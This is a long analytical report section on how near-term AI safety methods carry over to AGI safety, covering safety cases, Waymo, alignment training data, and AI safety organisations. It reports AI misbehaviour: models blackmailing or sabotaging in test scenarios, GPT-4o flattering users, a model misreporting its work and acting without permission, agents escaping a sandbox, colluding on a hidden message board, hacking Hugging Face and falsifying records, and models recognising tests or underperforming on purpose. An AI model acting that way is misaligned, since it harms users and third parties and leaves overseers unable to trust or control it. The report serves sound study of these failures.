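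### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil platforms after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988, and engineers also write them for aircraft, railways and nuclear plants. A 2020 standard, UL 4600, adapted them to self-driving vehicles. A company writing a safety case has to explain why the steps it has taken are enough, rather than just confirm that it took them, as it would with a checklist.

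In 2024 Clymer and colleagues proposed safety cases for advanced AI, built from four kinds of argument:

- The system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried.
- Outside controls would stop it.
- It could cause a catastrophe, but would not.
- Trustworthy AI advisers judge it to be safe.

Britain's AI Security Institute then worked on templates for such cases. In 2025, safety engineers at the University of York, who knew the older tradition well, extended it to the most advanced AI models.

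The calculation of combined failure rates had to change when redundancy moved from current applications to AGI safety. If two brakes fail independently, each once in 1,000 stops, both fail together once in a million stops. Two monitors watching a deceptive model are unlikely to fail independently, because a trick that fools one may fool the other for the same reason. If the first monitor misses one attempt in 1,000 and the second misses half of those, both fail once in 2,000 attempts, 500 times as often as the brakes.

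Nobody has measured whether safety cases make advanced AI safer, and it is hard to see how anyone could yet, since there have been no catastrophes to count. An aviation accident shows the danger of relying on them too much. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case had not dealt properly with the hazard, and an official review found that the people responsible had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. A company eager to release a model could easily make the same mistake.

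### Self-driving cars as a test of Casper's prediction

Self-driving cars have gone well by one important measure, so they are now a fair test of Casper's prediction that such success would yield tools for higher-stakes problems.

Waymo, the leading robotaxi company, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, with 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same areas was 3.77, so Waymo's was 82% lower. Its cars had about 180 injury crashes, and human drivers would have had about 1,020 over the same distance (El Español, *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre*, 2026). An independent study of about 50 million miles found a smaller but still large advantage, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than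 human drivers*, 2026).

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company paused driverless freeway rides across the country in November 2026 after California called its cars an "imminent hazard". Three of the cars had entered a closed construction zone, and another had tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May because of construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles for the same problem. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* also reports that Waymo cars drove into flooded streets, passed stopped school buses and shut down during a power cut.

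Both records can be accurate, because crash rates mostly reflect ordinary driving, where closed lanes are rare, and nobody was hurt in the freeway incidents that led to the ban. But many of the failures are what "robustness to distributional shift" was meant to describe, and fixing them has been difficult. One of two further recalls, described in AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, followed a crash in which an officer waved a car to a stop. When passing traffic briefly hid the officer, the car drove on as though the instruction had lapsed.

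It is difficult to name a technical method of Waymo's that AGI safety researchers have taken up. Detailed street maps are of no use to them. Neither is the company's strongest evidence, the crash rate. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation worked out in 2016 how far a fleet must drive without a single failure to show, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below some rate $\lambda$:

$$n = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

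A fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it matched the American road death rate of the time, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Waymo had driven roughly that far in total by June 2026. The same reasoning can't establish safety against a failure that must not happen even once, because there is only one world to test in.

Waymo uses safety cases, but AGI safety researchers could have found those in any branch of safety engineering. Waymo also enters a new city in stages, with specialists behind the wheel before the driverless service begins. AI companies release some models in stages too, but cautious people in most industries do something similar, so the practice need not have come from robotaxis.

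Cars have so far provided little support for the technical half of Casper's prediction, but the policy half looks more promising. California can keep Waymo off its freeways until the company demonstrates a fix, which puts the burden of proof on the developer, and federal recalls leave a public record of what went wrong. Casper said he would welcome this sort of bureaucracy. It is unclear whether it would work for an AI model, because a developer can't recall a model that people have downloaded.

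### Training a model to give advice

Like Waymo, which has had repeated trouble with construction zones, Anthropic found that correcting the failures it had seen in language models did not reliably prevent similar ones.

Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time in three fictional situations where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. They first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining very similar temptations, which lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also contained good reasoning about why to decline, the rate fell to 3%, and with almost three times as much text it fell to about 1%.

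A quite different set of examples worked as well with one twenty-eighth as much text. In these, a user faces the dilemma, such as whether to reach a reasonable goal by getting around the rules, and the AI only gives advice. The AI has no tools and nothing to gain. Training on this advice cut the model's own misbehaviour on the fictional tests to about zero. The quality of the advice mattered most. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave and why. Without the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

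The same company did all of this work, so nobody carried the method from one community to another. Instead, a skill moved from giving people sensible advice, which is an ordinary job for a chatbot, to refusing to blackmail an engineer, which is close to the centre of AGI safety. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues found that documents about the constitution, together with stories about AIs behaving well, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. That idea may have come from outside the company, where it at least had a forerunner. *Claude is now alignment pretrained* is by a forum writer who had been recommending something similar for a couple of years and was "absolutely delighted".

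Seven months later, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two posts conflict less than they seem to, because training on the 10,000 examples of declining temptation also generalised poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is another example of poor generalisation. Anthropic trained it on situations resembling the test, and it almost stopped blackmailing people, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

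The advice data may be one of the exceptions. Kutasov and colleagues tried many sets of examples, and the best of many attempts usually looks a little better than it is. However, the model trained on advice also did best on a broader assessment that the data wasn't designed to fit. Very low scores can also be misleading. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change at Google DeepMind, recalls that Sonnet 4.5 seemed to show no misalignment until researchers found that it had recognised the tests. The older models in the advice experiments couldn't have read about the blackmail scenario in their original training, but they might still have suspected that they were being tested.

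### What the transfers required

The methods that transferred well had a test that both communities accepted. Employers, fairness researchers and AGI safety researchers can all use the same measurement from a comparison of paired résumés. Raters' preferences provided a shared test for chatbots. Unlearning had none at first, because deleting a customer's record and removing knowledge of weapons are different tasks. A public set of questions served as the test until retraining the models showed that it was inadequate. Safety cases still lack a shared test, so two experts can disagree about whether a case is good and have no measure, such as a crash rate, to settle the question.

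Methods also moved more easily when someone knew both literatures. Marks studied truth before studying hiring, the York engineers knew about vehicles before they wrote about advanced AI, and the people who trained simulated robots went on to train language models. The advice data never left the company, so no such person was needed.

Open code and data matter because few people will rebuild a method from a description. Karvonen and Marks published theirs, but they could edit only models with public weights. They measured bias in the commercial models and couldn't try the remedy on them. The advice case is weakest on openness. Other companies can copy the method, but they don't have Anthropic's models or training system, and Kutasov and colleagues warn that details they didn't document may matter. Waymo has released sensor recordings for research, but it withholds much of what would help outsiders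 study its failures. In a campaigner's article, *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure*, Hatlestad (2026) complains that the company's reports to the state have been blacked out where they would show where its cars stall and for how long.

Finally, a method moves between fields only if people in one have a reason to look at work in the other. OpenAI wanted a model that followed instructions, biosecurity researchers feared weapons, and people who hoped to monitor a model's reasoning needed a realistic example of misleading reasoning. An AGI safety researcher has no such reason to read about lane closures. This may explain the lack of transfer from cars better than any technical obstacle, and it is the easiest of the four conditions to change.

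These examples don't show how often transfer fails. This section includes four of the five methods because they moved from one field to the other, and the advice data because a skill did, so it leaves out methods that never moved. Those methods may meet the four requirements just as often. If the two fields duplicate each other's work, as Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn, it would also be hard to distinguish a borrowed method from a rediscovered one. A better study would list every remedy presented at FAccT in a single year, before their outcomes were known, and five years later count those that AGI safety researchers had used.

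## Anticipated failures that now occur in deployed systems

In 2022, the commenter with the three wishes named deception and inner misalignment as questions for a forward-looking field. By 2026, OpenAI had reversed an update to one model and shelved a second over related faults, and agents running on a third had broken into another company's computers. Only the first model was in public use at the time. The other two were running inside OpenAI, so their failures were current but did not occur in a product.

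### A chatbot that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the model began to flatter users. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI missed the problem before launch, but users noticed it, and the company began restoring the earlier version three days later.

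About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a rare bad answer could reach many of them. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes an exchange in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. OpenAI listed mental health and emotional over-reliance among its concerns.

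AGI safety researchers already had an explanation for GPT-4o's sycophancy. In 2021 one of them, Ajeya Cotra, warned that training on human approval could produce "sycophants", models that seek approval at the expense of what people really want. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* defines AI sycophancy in almost the same terms and treats the GPT-4o episode as a matter for oversight. In its own account, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it trains on signals such as users' thumbs-up ratings and had focused too much on short-term feedback.

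To see how this can go wrong, suppose trained raters give a frank answer 5 points and a flattering one 4, but 60% of users approve of the frank answer and 80% approve of the flattering one. If the reward is the raters' score plus twice the approval rate, the frank answer gets a higher reward, 6.2 compared with 5.6. If the approval rate is multiplied by ten instead, the flattering answer gets 12 and the frank one 11.

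Someone who studied recommender systems could have given the same explanation without mentioning AGI, since Casper's example of people clicking on videos they later regret has the same structure. GPT-4o also seems to have learned what OpenAI rewarded, and the reward was wrong, so the episode is not a clear case of inner misalignment.

### A model that misreported its work

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but its own alignment tests found problems first. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes failed to disclose accurately what it had or had not done. It also went ahead without asking the user's permission, at times using outside tools when this could be unsafe.

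Nobody outside the company is known to have been harmed, but the two faults would have mattered to customers because OpenAI intended the model for ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex. When the agent reports that it has tested some software, a programmer needs to know whether it really did.

In Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off in training against these faults: a model should stay within its instructions, but it shouldn't give up at the first difficulty. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on what the company calls laziness but had gotten worse on honesty and permission.

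This deception was also relatively easy to detect, because a tester can compare an agent's claim that it ran a program with a record of the programs it ran. Christiano was more worried about statements that people have no independent way to check, and success on the first kind of test is weak evidence about those.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models, mainly a research model that it never meant to release. Agents running on these models escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They also compromised some of OpenAI's research computers.

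Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself by running ordinary anomaly detection on its security records, without access to the attacking model's internals. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that someone had reached internal datasets and credentials, but found no tampering with the public models. The company didn't yet know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's alarm went off three days later, although OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that one of the company's teams had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May.

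OpenAI then let in outside investigators, including Cotra, who now works at METR, an organisation that evaluates the risks of advanced AI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying to understand how the test was scored more than to steal its answers.

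OpenAI's explanation begins with reward hacking, one of the five "concrete problems" of 2016. During training, the research model had increasingly cheated by probing the systems around it, and had been rewarded for some of this. Impossible tasks added to the problem. The test included 898 tasks, of which 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most agents had already obtained the required answer by cheating, but thought that the scorer would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack did not raise their scores.

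The episode comes closer to inner misalignment than the flattery did, but the evidence is mixed. To the extent that training rewarded cheating, the reward was at fault. OpenAI also believes that the secret communication grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work together. If so, the agents carried a habit that was wanted in training into a setting where it wasn't, much like the maze program that keeps looking for green things.

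Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking another company was probably unauthorised, but continued anyway. Bowman's guide had warned that a system can know what people want without being restrained by it. Other agents refused to take part, which is harder to reconcile with the idea that all such machines seek power.

Reward hacking helps to explain why the agents attacked, but a safety engineer from another industry might emphasize the lax procedure that explains why nobody stopped them. OpenAI had run the test without protections that it uses in its products. When it later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the agents' tendency to compromise computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also found that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have raised an alarm over a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

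OpenAI chose the dates that the outside investigation covered and could remove non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues judged that nothing important to their conclusions was missing. They had more than a thousand very long records to read and left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. About 7% of the records they evaluated also contained small falsifications by the agents under investigation. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a forum copy of the report, wanted investigators to have the access and independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes.

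### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His office alleged that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company had tested models it knew were dangerous, using a flawed environment and without proper oversight. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta dismissing "science fiction fantasies" of rogue AI and blaming a culture that put growth ahead of safety.

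California is suing OpenAI under general laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. It wants court orders, the return of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Attorney General Rob Bonta also alleges that OpenAI reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. No court has ruled on these claims. An OpenAI spokesperson said the suit singles out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

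Christiano expected regulation for catastrophic AI risk to look extremely different from regulation for present harms. In this lawsuit, a state is applying ordinary business law to a loss of control, and citing OpenAI's own finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. This somewhat supports Casper's side of the argument. But such a lawsuit comes after the damage, and no court could order a company to pay back its profits if the catastrophe had killed everyone.

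People can also object to how companies handle these failures without fearing extinction. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in 2026 and called for a change of culture at AI companies. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes Robinson's worries as mundane.

### Companion chatbots and children

AGI safety concepts explain less about the harm that companion chatbots may do to children. Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. In 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of the characters, died by suicide. Other families also sued, alleging that the company had made a product that encouraged dependence and had failed to protect minors from it.

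Families discovered these harms, often too late. By contrast, GPT-4o's users complained within days because the flattery annoyed them. A lonely child who likes talking to a character has no reason to complain and may give only positive ratings.

Better alignment could help with part of the problem, for example by making a chatbot direct suicidal users to help more reliably. But a character that keeps a 13-year-old talking until two in the morning may be doing what its designers wanted, which would make it aligned by Christiano's definition. The decisions that matter are whether to offer the product to children, how to check users' ages and whether to profit from longer conversations. Researchers studying those decisions need child psychology and consumer law more than a theory of deceptive machines.

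Governments have started to treat such harms as a product safety issue. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging among other things that ChatGPT put children at great risk (SiliconANGLE, *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). The legal grounds include deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026). California's case over the break-in uses some of the same grounds, so the two kinds of harm are more alike legally than in their technical causes.

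### Safety that depends on limited ability

None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe. Today's models may be safe mainly because they can't yet cause one, which is one reason to keep a separate category for catastrophic failures.

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR reviewed that part of Anthropic's Risk Report in October and, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, questioned the methods but accepted the conclusion. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling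 out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

METR was therefore relying on the first of the four arguments in Clymer and colleagues' safety cases, that a system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. This argument expires as models improve. The risk can be written roughly as a product:

$$\text{risk} = P(\text{able}) \times P(\text{tries} \mid \text{able}) \times P(\text{succeeds} \mid \text{able and tries})$$

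With invented values of 1%, 10% and 50%, the risk is 0.05%. If the chance that the model is able to cause a catastrophe rises from 1% to 60%, the risk rises to 3%, even though its alignment and the safeguards have not changed.

The change could come quickly. In another investigation, described in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of 1.3 to 3 times.

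### Whether today's tests will still work

Continuing to test each new model may not solve the problem, because a more capable model may also be better at recognising a test. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic concedes in its Risk Report that its models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that they could deliberately perform badly on tests of dangerous abilities. Deliberate underperformance is a particular problem for METR's argument, because a model that hid its abilities would appear too limited to be dangerous.

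Bayes' rule shows how much a passed test loses in value. Let $M$ mean that a model has a dangerous goal:

$$P(M \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid M)\,P(M)}{P(\text{pass} \mid M)\,P(M) + P(\text{pass} \mid \text{not } M)\,P(\text{not } M)}$$

Suppose $P(M)$ is 10% before the test and a harmless model passes 95% of the time. A dangerous model that never detects the test passes 20% of the time, so a pass lowers the probability of danger to 2.3%. If the dangerous model detects three-quarters of tests and behaves like a harmless model in those, a pass lowers the probability only to 8.2%. If it detects every test, a pass leaves the probability at 10%.

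Researchers can already study this problem because current models recognise some tests. But a method that detects this recognition in today's models may miss it in a model that doesn't write down its suspicions. OpenAI's result about its monitors has a similar weakness, because the company ran its current system on an incident it had already investigated, and the next incident may look different.

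Engineers usually learn from failures, as OpenAI did from the flattery and the break-in. OpenAI could restore an older model within days, and Hugging Face could rebuild its machines. A method that improves through such corrections may work well until the first failure that nobody can correct. Only systems powerful enough to cause such a failure pose this problem, and experience with recoverable failures doesn't entirely remove it.

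Some researchers doubt that future failures will look like a machine pursuing the wrong goal. Kinne (2026), in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*, discusses a paper from Anthropic researchers who expect something closer to industrial accidents. They separated consistent errors from scattered ones, which in the simplest case means splitting the average squared error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

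If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 14 has a bias of 4 and no variance. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has no bias and a variance of 16. Both have an average squared error of 16, but only the first is wrong in a consistent direction. In the study, errors became more scattered as tasks became harder.

If this pattern holds for much more capable systems, near-term work on reliability and accidents would carry over better than Christiano expected. Kinne objects that the method needs questions with known right answers, so it can't measure how a system behaves in open-ended work. The break-in at Hugging Face also fits neither description well. Hundreds of agents pursued the same unwanted aim for days, which looks coherent, but they got in one another's way and gained nothing from the attack. A scattered error can still be catastrophic if the system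 controls something dangerous enough.

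## Organisations, money and the case for a separate community

A company that sells a flattering chatbot learns from its customers that the flattery is a problem. It gets no such warning of a failure that can happen only once, so someone has to pay people to study such failures in advance. This is the practical case for a distinct and accessible AGI safety community, the commenter's third wish.

To be distinct, a community needs its own problems, its own money and somewhere to publish. To be accessible, it needs training and a way in for people who don't already know its members. By 2026 AGI safety had most of these things, but in a different form from AI ethics:

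| | AGI safety | AI ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | Loss of control, deception, supervising systems smarter than people | Discrimination, consent, appeals against automated decisions |
| Money | About $400 million in 2025 from the largest funder | About $100 million a year promised by ten foundations |
| Training | Short fellowships and online courses, mostly outside universities | Mostly university degrees in computing, law and social science |
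| Places to publish | Alignment Forum, company blogs, preprints, large machine-learning conferences | FAccT, AIES, large machine-learning conferences |
| Way in | Applying to a fellowship or a company | Applying for a degree or submitting a paper |

The two sums aren't directly comparable, because the ten foundations also pay for work on subjects such as education and employment.

### Safety teams inside AI companies

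In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured so far. It clearly separated this team from the staff who would continue working on the safety of ChatGPT and on bias, disinformation and over-reliance.

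The team lasted less than a year. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never got close to 20% and that managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips. According to one of them, nobody had settled how to count the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1–2% a year at first and most of the total in the fourth. Under the last reading, giving the team 1% in its first year would have been consistent with the promise.

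Ilya Sutskever, one of the team's two leaders, was also on the board that fired OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Altman soon came back, and Sutskever never returned to work. The team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its chips, though one of Kahn's sources thought it had been short of chips from the beginning. In May 2024 Sutskever and the other leader, Jan Leike, resigned. OpenAI then disbanded the team and gave its remaining members, about 25 people, other work. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

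Separation had allowed the team to do research that no product needed, including a paper on how a weaker model might supervise a stronger one. It probably also made the team vulnerable, because stopping the research would not harm any product.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that the company would put more emphasis on testing the models it was developing. Fortune (2024) reported that it had also set up a safety committee, which had 90 days to prepare recommendations for the board. But in August Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had resigned, told Fortune (2024) that people who focused on AGI safety were "being increasingly marginalized".

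OpenAI went on creating and dissolving separate teams. In October 2024 it closed one that worked on readiness for AGI. Another, on "mission alignment", was meant to promote the company's aim of making AGI benefit everyone. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in early 2026 that the team's seven members had moved to other teams.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness, the team that assessed whether its models could cause a catastrophe. OpenAI denied this, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), but both sides describe much the same arrangement. Different people now lead the work on cybersecurity, on biological and chemical risks, and on AI that improves itself, and all report to Saachi Jain.

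Calcalist reported that Brockman defended the change as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development". One reasonable argument for it is that a central team's warnings are easy to ignore, while specialists who sit next to the engineers can act on what they find. But no single team now has a view of all the safety work, and TNW points out that the people who judge a model may work in the teams that want to release it.

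OpenAI can still slow a model down under the new arrangement, as it did in early August with one whose hacking ability had reached what the company called a critical threshold. This decision doesn't show whether integration works better than a separate team, because outsiders can't see how many warnings had no effect.

Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year, soon after Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems. These departures are hard to interpret as one community winning at the other's expense.

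Google DeepMind has kept its separate AGI safety team, which had between 30 and 50 members in 2024, depending on who is counted. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) describes it as the company's main group working directly on technical approaches to existential risk. The team used to avoid the problems that mattered most to Gemini, Google's current model, because those problems took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks.

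It has since changed its approach for three reasons. Current models now seem similar to the systems that might greatly speed up AI research, so progress on aligning one may carry over to the other. Some of their features may also persist in later models. And if AI soon begins to automate AI research, a near-future Gemini could be doing that research, so that particular model has to be aligned.

The team now chooses projects that seem likely to generalise, then works with Gemini's developers to get them into the product. For example, it helped to build probes that detect misuse of Gemini. Two years ago the team did much of the work on Google's framework for managing severe risks. Many teams across the company now share that work.

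Separation protected years of research on problems such as how a weak supervisor could train a much stronger system, but it may have made safety work harder to implement later. Rohin Shah, who leads the team, said in a December 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that getting safety work implemented within a company that has competing constraints was a bigger challenge than working out what to do. A team that had always worked on Gemini might have found implementation easier, but it might also have had less AGI safety research to implement.

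This is largely the team's own account of its success, and two companies are too few to show why one team survived and the other didn't. Still, DeepMind's team could offer product developers something they needed, while Superalignment depended on a vague promise and one powerful colleague.

### Conferences

FAccT and AIES let AI ethics researchers publish work that might do badly at a machine-learning conference, such as a legal analysis of who is liable for a biased decision. But few AGI safety researchers see it there, because they seldom publish at those conferences.

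AGI safety researchers made the opposite choice and published on forums. Anyone can read a forum post the day it is finished, and its author doesn't have to persuade a reviewer that AI systems might one day deceive their developers. But newcomers have to work out which posts are good, and university hiring committees may give forum posts little weight. Academics who could contribute to AGI safety therefore have a career reason to work on something else.

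The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, tries to bring both communities together. Roytburg and Miller wrote the first version of their co-authorship study for this audience and recommended more shared venues and joint research programmes.

The two communities can hold a joint conference without giving up their separate ones, so they lose little except time. Its weakness is that it attracts people who already want to talk to each other, which was also a problem for Bo and colleagues' survey. Nobody has yet tested whether attendees go on to write papers together, or whether they would have done so anyway. A first study could compare attendees' co-authors before and after 2025 with those of similar researchers who didn't attend.

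### The British institute

When the British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it wanted the institute to study everything from bias and misinformation to the loss of human control over AI. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and other crimes, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

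The narrower remit kept work on severe risks from being spread too thinly and from getting caught up in arguments about which opinions a chatbot should express. It may also have made it easier to cooperate with the new US administration. The institute now provides AGI safety researchers outside government with money as well as expertise. In July 2025 it launched a fund for alignment research, initially worth £15 million, and invited applications from fields such as economics and cognitive science.

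People who study discrimination lost a potential ally with unusual access to unreleased models. The loss is perhaps smaller than it sounds, because Karvonen and Marks measured bias in leading commercial models without special access, whereas a government would much rather know before release whether a model can help to make a biological weapon. Other British bodies, including the equality and data-protection regulators, also deal with discrimination, though they can't usually examine a model before its release.

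The government kept some near-term work and dropped the part most closely associated with AI ethics, so the change was not a clean split between present and future harms. Fraud is a present harm, and the institute has continued to study how people use chatbots for emotional support.

### Funders

Philanthropic funding is similarly divided. The Ford and MacArthur foundations fund work on AI's effects on rights, jobs and democracy, while Coefficient Giving funds much of the work on AGI safety.

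Specialised donors let researchers pursue questions that other funders might think strange. A researcher who studies how a machine should reason about a smarter successor can get a grant without having to invent a near-term application, such as hiring. Similarly, groups that Ford funds, such as the Algorithmic Justice League, don't have to argue that biased software might lead to extinction.

The drawback is dependence on a few donors. The FTX Future Fund was briefly one of the largest funders of work on the long-term future, including AGI safety. Its money came from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022, about a month before Christiano and Casper wrote their posts. The fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund probably couldn't honour many of the grants it had promised. A wider range of donors would have made the collapse less damaging.

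The division has never been complete. The Future of Life Institute is best known for its concern with existential risk, but its first grant programme also paid for some work on the economic and legal effects of AI. More recently, Coefficient Giving gave a grant to Karvonen, who studied hiring bias. A funder with one main aim can therefore support work that serves the other community when the methods overlap.

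### What models of scientific networks suggest

Separation could have an intellectual benefit as well as a financial one, because if everyone hears the same discouraging result, they may all abandon an idea that was worth testing again.

Zollman (2025) defines network epistemology as the study of how the structure of social networks affects which beliefs people acquire, pass on and abandon. O'Connor and Weatherall's model of distrustful doctors is one example. It builds on earlier models in which everyone trusts everyone else, but people may not hear about all of their colleagues' results. In 2007, Zollman used such a model in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* to study how much scientists should communicate.

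Imagine four medical researchers, A, B, C and D, who know how well an old treatment works but not whether a new one is better or worse. Each has a credence, $p$, that the new treatment is better, and tests it only if $p$ is above 0.5. At first, only C and D have credences that high.

The new treatment really is better, but C and D are unlucky and both get mildly unfavourable results. Each such result had a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. A researcher who hears $k$ of these results updates as follows:

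$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1 - p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_{\text{old}}}{1 - p_{\text{old}}} \times \left(\frac{0.4}{0.6}\right)^{k}$$

If everyone hears both results, all four credences fall below 0.5. Nobody tests the new treatment again, so nobody discovers the mistake. The chance of both results being unfavourable was 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%.

Zollman points out that D would have continued if D hadn't known about C's result. One way to arrange this is to put the four in a ring, in the order A, C, B, D, and let each person hear only from the two neighbours:

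| Researcher | Starting credence | If everyone hears everything | In the ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.51 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| D | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.56 |

In the ring, D runs another experiment. If D then gets three favourable results in a row, B hears about them, B's confidence in the treatment rises to 0.59, and B starts testing it too. But there is a 40% probability that D's next result is also unfavourable, in which case D gives up as well.

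Zollman simulated small groups thousands of times. Both good and bad news spread slowly in groups connected in a ring. These groups found the truth most often but took longest, while fully connected groups were the fastest and the most likely to settle on the worse treatment.

Zollman extended the model in 2010 and applied it to stomach ulcers. After a widely read 1954 study found no bacteria in the stomach, most researchers spent more than two decades dismissing the largely correct idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Whether better communication caused this delay is disputed. In the extended model, stubborn researchers can also keep an unpopular idea alive, but a group that is both stubborn and poorly connected may disagree indefinitely.

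These benefits are fragile. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) repeated the simulations with a wider range of settings. In Zollman's version, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, which makes them very hard to tell apart. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage fell to less than two percentage points when the better treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5%.

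Isolation made larger groups only slightly more accurate and much slower. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring found the truth in 100% of simulations and the fully connected group in 99.12%. The ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the fully connected group. Isolation made a noticeable difference to accuracy only when there were few researchers, little data and nearly equal theories.

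Even in those cases, Rosenstock and colleagues saw better remedies than limiting communication between researchers, ones that wouldn't require anyone to ignore good evidence. Some researchers could keep testing the less popular theory, or the whole group could demand more data before giving up on it.

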